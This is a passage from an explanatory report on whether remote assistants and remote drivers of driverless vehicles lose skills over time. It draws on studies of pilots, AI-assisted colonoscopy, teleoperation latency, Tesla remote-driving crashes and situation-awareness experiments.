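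About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% with both aids off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76), but were no worse at hand-flying. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep their navigation skills, while those who let it run lose them. The correlations fit this explanation, but they would also appear if some pilots are more distractible and lose track during any task that demands sustained attention. With 16 people, the study cannot separate the two explanations.

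The study also cannot establish how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them on the same tasks when they were in full practice. The evidence of their earlier competence is their own recollection of their training. Three of the 16 did not report considerable early training with puzzling instruments, so some may never have learned to diagnose them. In the airspeed failure, every airspeed reading was false, so the pilots lacked information as well as practice, and a pilot fresh from training might also have set off the stall warning.

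### Doctors with and without an AI aid

Pilots may go years without navigating by beacon, but the doctors in the best-known recent study of lost skill in medicine still did the task unaided some of the time. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish clinics that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The software was on or off depending on the date. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with unaided examinations from the three months after.

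The main measure was the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 of these examinations, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

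Because the study was observational, something other than the software may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The two clinics that had started with the highest detection rates fell the most, perhaps partly because their initial rates were high by chance. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced. That difference was not statistically significant, but it may mean that the patients or the working conditions had changed. Budzyń and colleagues interpret it instead as a sign that earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already suffered.

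If the software did cause the drop, forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The doctors still performed 648 of 1,382 examinations without the software after it was introduced, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. They may have come to depend on the highlights and searched less carefully when none appeared. Fortune (2025) reported that Romańczyk suspected overreliance on AI was part of the cause. Budzyń and colleagues also cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while such software was running.

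Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed the term "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, one of the letters the journal published in reply. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to others. A doctor might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. They argued that this becomes dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong, and recommended regular sessions with the software off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied in the same journal that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that better trials must establish whether the effect is real.

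Two other studies found no such effect. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*) put similar software in half of the examination rooms at one centre and analysed 4,712 matched examinations over three years. Detection in the rooms without software did not decline, and doctors who were good at finding adenomas at the start improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the software. It also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, but Budzyń and colleagues report no such pattern and had no inexperienced doctors in their sample.

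The second study, from Norway, is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with the software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before that period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterward, but the difference between before and after almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had carried out each examination.

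Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may be a temporary habit that fades when the aid is gone. This would fit reliance better than skill decay. But the Norwegian figures combine all of a doctor's examinations after the software was removed, more than 200 for some doctors. If the doctors did worse at first and then recovered with practice, the drop might not show in the average. Tatel used only first attempts to avoid the same problem.

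Remote assistants may resemble the endoscopists more than pilots who have not navigated by beacon for years. An assistant at Motional or May Mobility reviews a scene after the vehicle has proposed a plan, much as the endoscopists looked at an image that software had already marked. The assistant could become less observant even while working regularly. If that happened, handling more requests of the same kind might not help, because each would come with a plan.

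### Does judgement fade faster than control?

Arthur and colleagues, Mengelkoch and colleagues, and Casner and colleagues all found bigger problems with mental tasks than with physical ones. But their findings are weaker evidence than this agreement suggests for concluding that a remote assistant's judgement decays more easily than a remote driver's steering.

The 1998 review is hard to interpret because its task groups overlapped. Skill declined more on continuous tasks than on fixed sequences (1.04 against 0.71 standard deviations), contrary to earlier research. Arthur and colleagues explained this by noting that the great majority of their continuous tasks were also cognitive. But if the groups overlapped that much, the averages cannot be used to tell which property caused the greater loss. The cognitive group also included memorising nonsense syllables, which has little in common with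 working out why a car has stopped behind a delivery van.

The advantage of physical skills may also shrink over longer gaps. Tatel repeated the 1998 analysis using only motor-skill studies from the same period. Accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations in the first week, compared with 1.01 in the original, and by 2.51 after more than a year, compared with 1.27. This reversal may not be real, because the two analyses used different sets of studies and the figures for more than a year rest on seven and three data points respectively. Still, results after a week don't show that someone can steer well after two years.

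Practice may also explain the pilots' results. Eleven of the 16 said that they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to keep their skills sharp, and none said the same of beacon navigation. By the pilots' own account, then, the better-preserved skill was the one they practised more. Practice cannot fully explain the results, because only two of the pilots ever practised with the flight director off too, and the group still flew acceptably without it. The 1971 experiment avoids this problem because its pilots stopped practising everything at once. It is the best evidence that the two kinds of skill fade differently, though it covers only four months.

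The pilots and doctors are also only stand-ins for remote operators. Tatel's categories of real-world tasks include medicine, sport, the military and transport, but none is specifically for operating vehicles remotely.

Judgement may fade faster without use, but remote assistants use theirs on every shift. The pilots had trouble with mental work that the automation had taken over, whereas assistants still have to read street scenes for the ADS. On this evidence, the judgement most at risk is the kind assistants seldom need, such as recognising a rare failure, or the kind they can skip when given a proposed plan. Most assistant jobs give no practice in steering. If an assistant learns remote driving and then only gives advice, the average for motor skills suggests that after about six and a half months they could have lost half of the accuracy gained in training.

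## Remote driving and the loss of vehicle-control skill

Remote driving requires skills that ordinary driving does not. The video is slightly delayed and has no depth, and the operator's seat does not move with the car. A licensed driver has to learn to cope with these differences at the remote desk, so an operator could lose this skill even while driving to work every day.

### Steering by an old picture

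In remote driving, latency delays both the camera picture sent to the driver and the commands sent to the car. Suppose the car starts to drift left. The driver sees the drift late and steers right, but for a moment the picture shows no response, so the driver steers further. When the car responds, it swings too far to the right and needs another correction. The driver can avoid this by making a small correction and waiting for its effect, or by slowing down.

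Slowing down helps because the car covers less ground before it responds:

*distance covered = speed × total delay*

During a total delay of 300 milliseconds (ms), a car travels 4.7 metres at 35 mph, 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 27 centimetres at 2 mph. The driver's reaction time adds to these distances. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a 2019 paper by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous.

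*A Delay Compensation Framework Based on Eye-Movement for Teleoperated Ground Vehicles* (2023) describes a simulator experiment in which nine young drivers completed 16 driving tasks in random order, three times each. One task had no added delay, and the other 15 paired each of five delays, from 200 to 1,000 ms, with each of three control methods. Delay affected the drivers' performance to a statistically significant degree (p < 0.001), and the size of the effect depended on the control method.

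An earlier simulator experiment, in *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022), also used nine licensed drivers. Their virtual driving experience came mostly from activities such as racing games, and none had driven with a delay, so the researchers gave them a training session to adapt. The researchers excluded runs in which the vehicle left the road for five seconds, rolled over or averaged less than 18 km/h. The results therefore omit the worst failures and any driver who coped by going very slowly. Both experiments show that people need to adapt to delay, but not how long the adaptation lasts after they stop practising.

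Delay can impair remote driving even at walking pace. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) measured how far a real vehicle's wheels were from the lane borders when it stopped after a remote operator changed lanes. With a 500 ms delay, a speed of 1.2 metres per second (2.7 mph) and no steering aid, the inner wheel ended up 15 centimetres over the line on average. There were only three trials, and the road's 5-degree bank may have contributed.

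The network causes only part of the delay, because the car's steering mechanism also takes time to respond. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared steering commands with the car's response over about 250 seconds of driving. The combined delay was usually low but reached 750 ms at times. The researchers judged the system safe below 20 km/h (12 mph) but had not tested that speed as a limit. At 20 km/h, a car covers 4.2 metres in 750 ms.

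*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that remote driving tolerates a small, steady delay better than one that keeps changing. This is plausible, since a driver can learn how far ahead to steer only if the delay stays constant.

Practice probably can't remove the whole problem. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) tested lane-keeping in a simulator, using only delayed images from one camera to follow the road. Instability appeared first on stretches that needed a lot of steering. No human drivers took part, so neither inexperience nor skill decay can explain the instability.

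### Why advice tolerates the same delay

McNamara gives Waymo's median one-way latency as about 150 ms for its US centres and 250 ms for those abroad. If the delay is the same in both directions, the round trip takes 300 or 500 ms. A Waymo car driven at 25 mph from the Philippines would travel another 5.6 metres before the remote driver saw it respond to the steering wheel. McNamara says this sensitivity to latency is why Waymo does not use remote driving.

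The same delay makes little difference to an assistant deciding which lane the cones close, because the decision takes seconds anyway and the cones won't have moved half a second later. The ADS also checks the advice before acting on it. Zoox told Markey that its vehicles would not act on guidance based on an outdated picture if that guidance conflicted with reality.

Delay matters more for questions whose answers can change quickly, such as whether there is a gap in oncoming traffic. An assistant may answer correctly based on the image after the road has changed, and safety then depends on the check by the ADS. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, no research or federal standard has established how much delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

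The companies' latency figures vary widely. Nuro reported 200 ms one way. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 ms, with a worst case of 500 ms. At Motional, information takes 300 ms to get from the vehicle to the assistant but only 80 ms to get back, so doubling a one-way figure gives only a rough estimate of the round trip. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that told Markey its operators may drive, did not provide a figure.

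### Learning to brake without feeling the car

The best data on regular remote drivers come from Vay, a car-sharing company whose staff drive its cars remotely in Las Vegas. The drivers sit at a desk with pedals, three screens and a steering wheel with force feedback. The screens show the car's predicted path, the current delay and the braking force. The company's published data cover driving in daylight and dry weather on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph.

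Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, analysed 14,292 km of driving by 25 remote drivers who were still gaining experience. Safety drivers in the car took over 183 times because of the remote driver's mistakes, about once every 78 km. Only two of these cases carried a significant risk of damage to the car. The most common type, with 104 cases, covered minor traffic violations and behaviour that made other road users react, but not with an emergency manoeuvre.

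Interventions fell steeply over each driver's first 400 km, or about 19 hours at the group's average speeds, and then levelled off. All the drivers had held an ordinary licence for at least two years, so the mistakes that led to interventions came from people who already knew how to drive.

*Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025), another analysis of the same drives, found that average speed rose from 11.2 mph among drivers with less than 200 km of experience to 14.4 mph among those with 500 to 800 km, so the drivers did not reduce their mistakes by slowing down. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) found that vehicle control improved with up to about 600 km of experience.

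Part of the improvement may come from changes in which drivers were measured. The figures for the first 200 km include all 25 drivers, but the next band includes only 18 and the last 16. If weaker drivers dropped out early, the averages would improve even if nobody learned. Hans also works for Vay, which has an interest in showing that people can learn to drive its cars.

In a survey of 19 Vay drivers, braking was the most common difficulty. Eleven described it as challenging, mainly because they could not feel the car slow down and found distance and speed hard to judge. Recordings from a partly different group of drivers point to the same problem. When these drivers braked late and hard for a stop sign or red light, they had been going faster than 12 mph in 89% of cases.

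Experienced drivers developed ways to compensate. One lined up a box on the screen with the stop line, and another released the accelerator a few metres before braking seemed necessary. A driver with more than 3,000 km of experience said that knowing when to start braking gently had become "second nature".

Vay's drivers practise vehicle control whenever they work, so the skill has little chance to decay. Hans and his colleagues showed how people acquire it, but they did not test anyone who had stopped driving remotely for several months. Any estimate of how fast the skill decays therefore has to rely on averages for other motor skills, which may not apply to remote driving.

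### Control as a last resort

Karen Steakley, a public policy director at Tesla, told Markey in a letter that the company's operators may drive a car only as the "final escalation maneuver", after every other option has failed.

Tesla allows remote driving so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. The operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, though elsewhere in the letter Steakley says the car must be stationary. Once the automated driving system grants access, the operator can drive at up to 10 mph. The software also limits acceleration and checks the connection and the vehicle's condition before accepting commands.

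The speed limit reduces the harm delay can do. At 10 mph, a car travels 2.2 metres in half a second, compared with 7.8 metres at 35 mph. But the rule also means operators get little practice at driving. If a typical takeover covered 50 metres, an operator would need 8,000 of them to reach the 400 km over which Vay's drivers improved most. The true distance could be longer or shorter, but no plausible figure would give an occasional driver that much experience quickly. As the ADS improves, takeovers should become rarer still, leaving each operator with less practice when one is needed.

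### Five crashes under remote control

Tesla has reported five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. The first two became public in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that both cars carried a safety monitor but no passengers. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* covers the third crash, and *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) covers the two most recent.

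The last column below shows how far a car would travel at the reported speed during an assumed half-second delay. Tesla has not disclosed the actual delay.

| Date and place | What happened | Speed | Distance in half a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not proceed. The operator accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph | 1.8 m |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation. The operator hit a temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph | 2.0 m |
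| May 2026, Houston | The operator was moving the car out of a dead-end road. It went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump | 2 mph | 45 cm |
| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV. The operator moved it forward and touched the SUV | 0.4 mph | 9 cm |
| August 2026, Austin | The operator was driving through an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster, and hit the dumpster | 1 mph | 22 cm |

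*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a commentary published on 24 November (Motorhead, 2026), reports that Tesla's count of crashes under remote driving was still five in NHTSA data through September. By then, Tesla had reported 43 robotaxi crashes in total. Motorhead also found no crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Neither company uses remote drivers, so this isn't evidence of how well their staff would drive.

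Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This is inevitable, because a takeover without a collision does not produce a crash report. Tesla does not disclose the number of takeovers, and Electrek acknowledges that nobody can calculate a crash rate without it. Five crashes would be a rate of 10% if there were 50 takeovers, but 0.1% if there were 5,000.

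The crashes also can't show whether the operators had lost any skill, because Tesla has not published how well they drove at the end of training or how long before each crash they had last driven remotely. Other explanations are at least as plausible. The Houston operator hit an object that Tesla describes as hidden, which suggests that the operator lacked information. In Dallas, the car was moving so slowly that it would have travelled only 9 centimetres during a half-second delay. The gap may have been narrower than that, or the operator may have misjudged it on the screen or had no clear view of the car's side.

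The fence crash looks most like poor control, since the operator accelerated and steered over a kerb. But even in that crash, the car could have travelled 1.8 metres before the operator saw it respond, and the operator may never have been good at remote driving.

The difficulty of the driving location also matters. Vay's drivers spent most of their time on ordinary streets, whereas Tesla's operators usually take over where the ADS has failed to proceed, so a full-time remote driver might also have touched the SUV in Dallas. A fair test would put frequent and occasional remote drivers in the same tight spaces, with the same cameras and delay, and record when each had last practised.

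### A control task inside an advisory job

Waymo's Event Response Team has a control tool that it had used only in training as of February 2026. McNamara says the tool is meant to get a car off a high-speed road when it has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained team member can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the traffic lane.

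This counts as remote driving under Shi and colleagues' test only if the prompt bypasses the car's planner. McNamara does not specify whether it does, but he says that no one at Waymo can start driving a car remotely.

Waymo's tool requires much less vehicle-control skill than Tesla's direct control. The team member does not have to make continuous steering corrections, and at 2 mph the vehicle travels only 27 centimetres during a 300 ms round-trip delay. Electrek compares the tool to the Houston rescue, but Tesla's operator could drive at up to 10 mph and had no reported restriction to fixed steering angles. Waymo's limits would make a steering mistake less likely, but they would not help anyone see an obstacle such as a tree stump in the grass.

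The team member still has to remember how the tool works, choose an angle, judge the space on the shoulder and decide when to move. This resembles the procedural knowledge that faded in the 1971 experiment, in which pilots retained their skill at handling the controls. If Waymo's team members lose any skill between training sessions, it may therefore be the procedure and related judgement more than the ability to steer.

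Some advisory jobs involve no vehicle control. Aurora and May Mobility give their assistants no way to control a vehicle, and Motional told Markey that its ADS cannot hand over driving authority. At Waymo, by contrast, the first real use of the vehicle-control tool could be on a freeway, with a car stopped in a live lane and traffic approaching at full speed.

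## Understanding a traffic scene after joining it midway

Remote drivers and remote assistants both join a traffic scene without having seen how it developed. Someone driving an ordinary car up to a blocked junction has watched it for several seconds and already knows that the van ahead is slowing and that a cyclist is somewhere on the right. A remote assistant sees the same junction all at once on a screen, perhaps in a city they have never visited, while the vehicle waits for a response.

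### Endsley's three levels

The engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels in the 1980s, in work with military pilots. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) apply these levels to remote operators in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*. At level 1, perception, the operator notices the road layout, the signs and the other road users. At level 2, comprehension, the operator works out what these mean for the task. For example, a pedestrian matters if they are crossing the lane the vehicle is about to use. At level 3, projection, the operator predicts what will happen next, such as a collision if the vehicle stays in that lane. Each level depends on the one below, so an operator who never notices the pedestrian cannot predict the collision.

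In practice, people may not go through the levels in order. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, showed eight driving videos to ten British drivers and asked after each one what was happening and what would happen next. The drivers often mixed the two in their answers. One described a bend and immediately added that they would slow down because they could not see round it.

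Some drivers also reported things that the videos did not show. One mentioned a second roundabout that did not exist, and another said a car had flashed its lights. A third said they had indicated before passing a vehicle, which the video could not have shown. Mutzenich and colleagues attribute this last report to the driver's expectations, since drivers are supposed to indicate. A remote assistant with only a few seconds to look could fill gaps in the same way without realising it.

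### A police officer at a closed junction

Police hand signals are a standard example of what software may fail to interpret. Graf's dissertation on teleoperation lists them among the situations that can require human help, and Shi and colleagues mention interpreting hand gestures as a possible task for remote assistants.

Suppose a burst water main has closed the far side of a crossroads. The traffic lights are off and a police officer is waving cars through. A driverless car, whose route goes straight on, has stopped at the line and asks whether it may proceed. The assistant needs to find out four things:

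- **Where the vehicle is.** The assistant can see cones across one road, but has to know which way the car is facing to tell whether that is the road it wants.
- **What happened before the request.** The live picture shows an officer with one arm moving. The recording shows that the last three cars to go were all in the next lane and all turned right. Watching the recording takes time, and the live scene changes meanwhile.
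- **Who else is moving.** With the lights off, pedestrians are crossing whenever they see a gap, and a cyclist is coming up beside the car.
- **What the vehicle intends.** If the car still plans to go straight on, permission to proceed could send it towards the cones.

Perception is seeing the officer's arm move. Comprehension is recognising that the officer is waving at the next lane, not at the car. Projection is realising that the officer is about to stop that lane and release the cross traffic, so an answer that is correct now may be wrong in five seconds.

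An assistant who sees the wave and immediately answers "yes" has perceived the scene correctly but misunderstood it. The ADS could still avoid driving into the cones or the cyclist, but it might not detect the misunderstanding, as may have happened when the Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin.

### How many seconds a newcomer needs

Even people sitting in the car need time to understand the traffic around them. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimated that a visually distracted driver needs about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. In a 2017 experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter, people watched short videos of a three-lane road and then reconstructed the positions of the other cars. They needed between 7 and 20 seconds of video to reconstruct the positions well, and 20 seconds or more to judge the cars' relative speeds.

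Remote operators may need longer still, especially if the vehicle cannot report what is wrong. In field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles that Scholtz and colleagues reported in 2004, operators took about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, but 162 seconds when it gave no cause. The vehicles drove over rough terrain and the equipment is more than 20 years old, so the gap between the two figures is more useful than the figures themselves. It suggests that a vehicle can save the remote assistant a lot of searching by sending a specific question, such as which lane the cones close.

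This catching-up time also limits how many vehicles one person can look after. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz used it to assess whether one operator could control several vehicles. More recently, in *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop*, Reisinger varied the warning time that 47 people received before simulated remote driving tasks in city traffic. A remote driver needs an adequate picture of the scene before touching the controls, whereas a remote assistant can usually keep looking while the vehicle stands still.

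### Thirty-four engineers at a remote assistance desk

The workplace study by Schrank and colleagues is one of the more detailed experiments on remote assistance itself. They built a desk with seven screens at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and analysed the results of 34 people aged 23 to 31, all with the kind of engineering qualifications German law requires of a technical supervisor. The participants explored the desk for up to ten minutes, and an experimenter then took them through each task.

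There were three tasks. In one, a puddle reflected the surrounding buildings, and the vehicle needed clearance to drive on. In another, a parked vehicle blocked the lane, and the participant set waypoints for a path through the oncoming lane. In the third, a road was closed, and the participant chose one of the alternative routes offered.

To imitate a busy control room, the researchers also had participants listen to a digit every five seconds and say whether it matched the previous one (1-back) or, in a harder version, the one two digits earlier (2-back). The table averages the results over the three tasks.

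| Memory task | Time to accept the request | Time from acceptance to solution | Awareness rating (−5 to 13) | Workload rating (1 to 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 s | 43.5 s | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| 1-back | 6.2 s | 40.6 s | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 2-back | 6.1 s | 47.4 s | 6.0 | 10.3 |

The 2-back task clearly lowered awareness ratings and raised workload. Its effect on speed is less certain. Participants took 6.8 seconds longer to solve the driving problem with 2-back than with 1-back, but the difference between 2-back and no memory task was not statistically significant. Practice may have hidden part of the slowdown, because participants always did the trials without a memory task before the others.

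The awareness figures also need some care because participants rated themselves. The score adds their understanding of the situation to the attention they had available, then subtracts the attention the situation demanded. Someone busy remembering digits will probably report less spare attention, so their score can fall even if they understand the junction just as well. The study timed participants but did not score whether their driving decisions were right.

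Schrank and colleagues concluded that companies should be cautious about giving assistants who are handling a request extra duties, such as talking to passengers. The review article *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* raises a related concern about proposals for one person to supervise more than 30 vehicles, because fragmented attention is one way the job differs from sitting in the car.

### More cameras, better cameras

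Giving operators more to look at does not always help. In one experiment from the doctoral thesis *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) tested 94 drivers online with 16 videos. After each video, they answered one question for each of Endsley's levels, such as what colour the traffic lights were, why they were waiting and which way they would go next. They got only about half right. Adding a rear-view picture lowered their scores slightly but significantly, although no question depended on it. Adding sound made no difference.

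The drivers also rated their confidence in each answer. When Mutzenich counted only confident correct answers, scores dropped by more than 25%. Some of the correct answers were therefore close to guesses, and a vehicle that receives a one-word answer cannot distinguish these from confident ones.

Highlighting road users is more promising than adding extra pictures. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) asked 37 drivers to tell a simulated shuttle when to turn left at a busy junction where the traffic signal had failed. The drivers had to find a gap among oncoming cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Fog cut visibility to 25 metres in half of the conditions, and the software drew boxes around the relevant road users in half.

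Fog lowered awareness ratings and led to more collisions. The boxes had the opposite effect on both. With boxes, people performed about as well in fog as in clear weather, though they took longer to decide. The camera's position made no significant overall difference to awareness or collisions, but it changed what people could see. From the driver's position, pedestrians walking alongside came into view only when they were 7.7 metres ahead of the vehicle's reference point, while both raised cameras showed them earlier.

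The researchers chose the views in these two experiments, but Mutzenich also ran one in which people had to search for themselves. Fifty-two drivers looked around 360-degree videos filmed from a stationary car, either by turning their heads in a headset or by dragging the picture on a screen with a mouse. They then decided whether the car should go left, right, forward or back. With the headset, they took about 80% as long as with the screen and were more than twice as likely to be right. Dragging a picture is clumsier than turning one's head, so some slow or wrong answers from remote assistants may have more to do with the mouse than with their ability to read traffic.

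*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) covers what information operators need for both remote driving and remote assistance. Such work can improve what operators see on their first day, but it leaves open how two years in the job affect their own abilities.

### A late start is not a lost skill

All the experiments above measured a temporary deficit. Everyone who joins a scene midway has it, even the most skilled and alert assistant, and it shrinks as they look at the scene. The extra burden of the 2-back task also ends when the digits stop.

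Skill decay would show up as a decline in the same assistant's performance over time. An assistant who needed eight seconds to understand a typical junction at the end of training might need twelve a year later, with the same screens and equally difficult junctions. Or they might still take eight seconds but no longer notice a cyclist. Either change would be easy to miss in daily work. A slow answer, for example, could always be explained by the assistant having only just joined the scene.

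### Does the job train scene reading or narrow it?

Remote assistance probably makes people better at understanding a scene they join midway. Assistants have to do this repeatedly, whereas drivers seldom do because they build up a picture of a junction as they approach it. At the rough estimate of 15 stops per Waymo shift, an assistant would join more than 3,000 scenes in 220 shifts. In the headset experiment, people's decisions became slightly faster with each trial over only 30 trials. That is consistent with practice improving the skill, though some of the gain may have come from getting used to the controls.

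The counterargument is that assistants can handle those 3,000 scenes without practising searching the whole scene for something nobody has asked about, which they would need to do to notice the officer at the crossroads. If the vehicle asks which lane the cones close and shows the camera that faces them, the assistant can answer correctly without looking anywhere else, and gets faster only at finding cones.

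Anticipation may also suffer because people can make thousands of predictions without improving if they rarely see the outcomes. A driver who expects a van to pull out finds out within seconds whether it does, but a Waymo assistant returns to the common pool once the car proceeds and may never learn whether the officer released the cross traffic.

Some of the best aids could add to the problem. The boxes in the fog experiment marked only the road users who mattered to the turn, so the software had already done part of the search. This made people safer during the experiment, but it is unclear whether people who work with such boxes for a year would still search well without them. The Polish endoscopy study raised the same question about software that marks growths.

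Two things weaken this second argument. Assistants who drive in their free time still practise wide search and anticipation, though through a windscreen rather than a set of cameras. Operators who can look around also seem to do so. Mutzenich cites early field trials in which operators first responded to a stuck vehicle by panning its cameras across the scene, although this added 18 seconds. The risk is therefore probably greatest for assistants who mostly answer closed questions from a fixed view, and smaller for those who draw paths, since they have to check where the vehicle could go.

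Both arguments could apply to the same person. An assistant could become very quick at answering the usual questions while getting worse at noticing anything unusual, and an average of their scores on the two skills would show no change.

### A test that could tell

The two arguments lead to the same prediction about speed on familiar questions, so a useful test has to measure more than that. One method is to show an assistant a recorded scene for a few seconds, blank the screen and ask about the scene. Researchers call this freeze-and-probe testing, and its best-known version is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They could vary how long the scene stays visible and plot how quickly each assistant comes to understand it.

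| Measurement over months in the job | If the job trains scene reading | If the job narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time needed to answer the vehicle's question | Falls | Falls |
| Relevant things noticed that the question did not mention | Rises | Falls |
| Correct predictions of what happens next | Rises | Stays level or falls |

Eye tracking would help explain the results but could not replace the questions. An assistant whose gaze covers less of the scene may have stopped searching or may have learned where to look, and people can look straight at a cyclist without noticing them. Freeze-and-probe tests are also imperfect because they partly test memory. Matthias Arend introduced SAMBA, an implicit measure of awareness, at the symposium where Schrank presented *Another Point of View*, a talk on the camera experiment. Arend proposed combining SAMBA with SAGAT for a fuller and less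 intrusive assessment.

The researchers would have to test the same assistants at the end of training and again after, say, 6, 12 and 24 months, using new scenes of equal difficulty. Comparing recruits with veterans on a single day would not be enough, because people who are bad at the job tend to leave it. The researchers would also have to test assistants who answer closed questions separately from those who draw paths, and include a group who took the same training but then did other work. They would need that last group to separate the effect of the job from the effect of a year's ordinary driving.

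None of these studies did this. Their participants were mostly engineers or ordinary drivers who attended for a few hours at most, and nobody retested them months later. The companies are better placed to do it because they have the recordings and the staff. Waymo already measures its assistants' correctness and handling time. But handling time should fall whichever argument is right, and a correctness score would reveal narrowing only if it also covered hazards outside the vehicle's request.

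## Diagnosing a stuck vehicle, and how often anyone practises it

An assistant can understand a street scene perfectly and still fail to get the car moving. Suppose a driverless car stops on an open street where steam is rising from a manhole, and requests help. The camera shows a clear road, but the assistant still has to diagnose the stop by working out what the automated driving system (ADS) has got wrong, if anything, and which answer would put it right. Assistants who drive in their free time practise reading traffic, but they can practise diagnosis only at work.

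### From symptom to answer

To diagnose the stop, the assistant identifies a possible cause, checks it against the displays and chooses an input that would help if that cause is correct. At least three causes could explain why the car in the steam stopped.

| Possible cause | What the assistant could check | Input that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS has detected the steam as a solid object | The drawing of the car's surroundings shows an object where the steam is | Identify the object as harmless |
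| The ADS has misread an old roadworks sign by the kerb as a lane closure | The drawing shows an empty lane, and the recording shows the car slowing as it neared the sign | Confirm that the lane is open |
| A worker is crouching behind the steam | The recording shows the worker walking there a few seconds earlier | None, because the car is right to wait |

Telling the car that the steam is harmless would solve the problem in the first row, do nothing in the second and increase the danger in the third. A remote assistant who has often dealt with steam may be tempted to skip the check.

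Psychologists who study industrial plants call this kind of reasoning fault-finding. In *Training and transfer of a structural fault-finding strategy*, Munley and Patrick (1997) taught it with descriptions and diagrams of the flow through five chemical plants. Trainees learned to identify features such as the direction of flow, and to work out which symptoms a given failure would produce. Someone who can do this can also reason backwards from the symptoms to the faulty part of the plant.

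A remote assistant can reason about an ADS in much the same way, because information flows through it from sensing to planning to action. If the drawing shows a solid object in the steam, the mistake was in sensing. If it shows an empty lane, the assistant can check the car's plan next, if the display includes it.

### A working model that goes out of date

This reasoning requires the assistant to know roughly what the ADS detects well, what it tends to misread and how it uses each kind of answer. Ordinary driving doesn't teach this, because drivers don't have to work out whether the car has mistaken steam for a wall. According to McNamara, Waymo's training includes lectures on the system's concepts and capabilities, and simulations that play back real events. Assistants presumably learn the rest from the requests they handle.

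A software update can make an assistant's mental model of the ADS wrong overnight. Suppose that out of 100 stops near steam, 80 happen because the ADS mistakes the steam for a solid object and 20 happen for other reasons. An update then prevents 95% of the steam errors, leaving 24 stops, four of them caused by steam. An assistant who still answers "harmless" out of habit is now right about 17% of the time, down from 80%.

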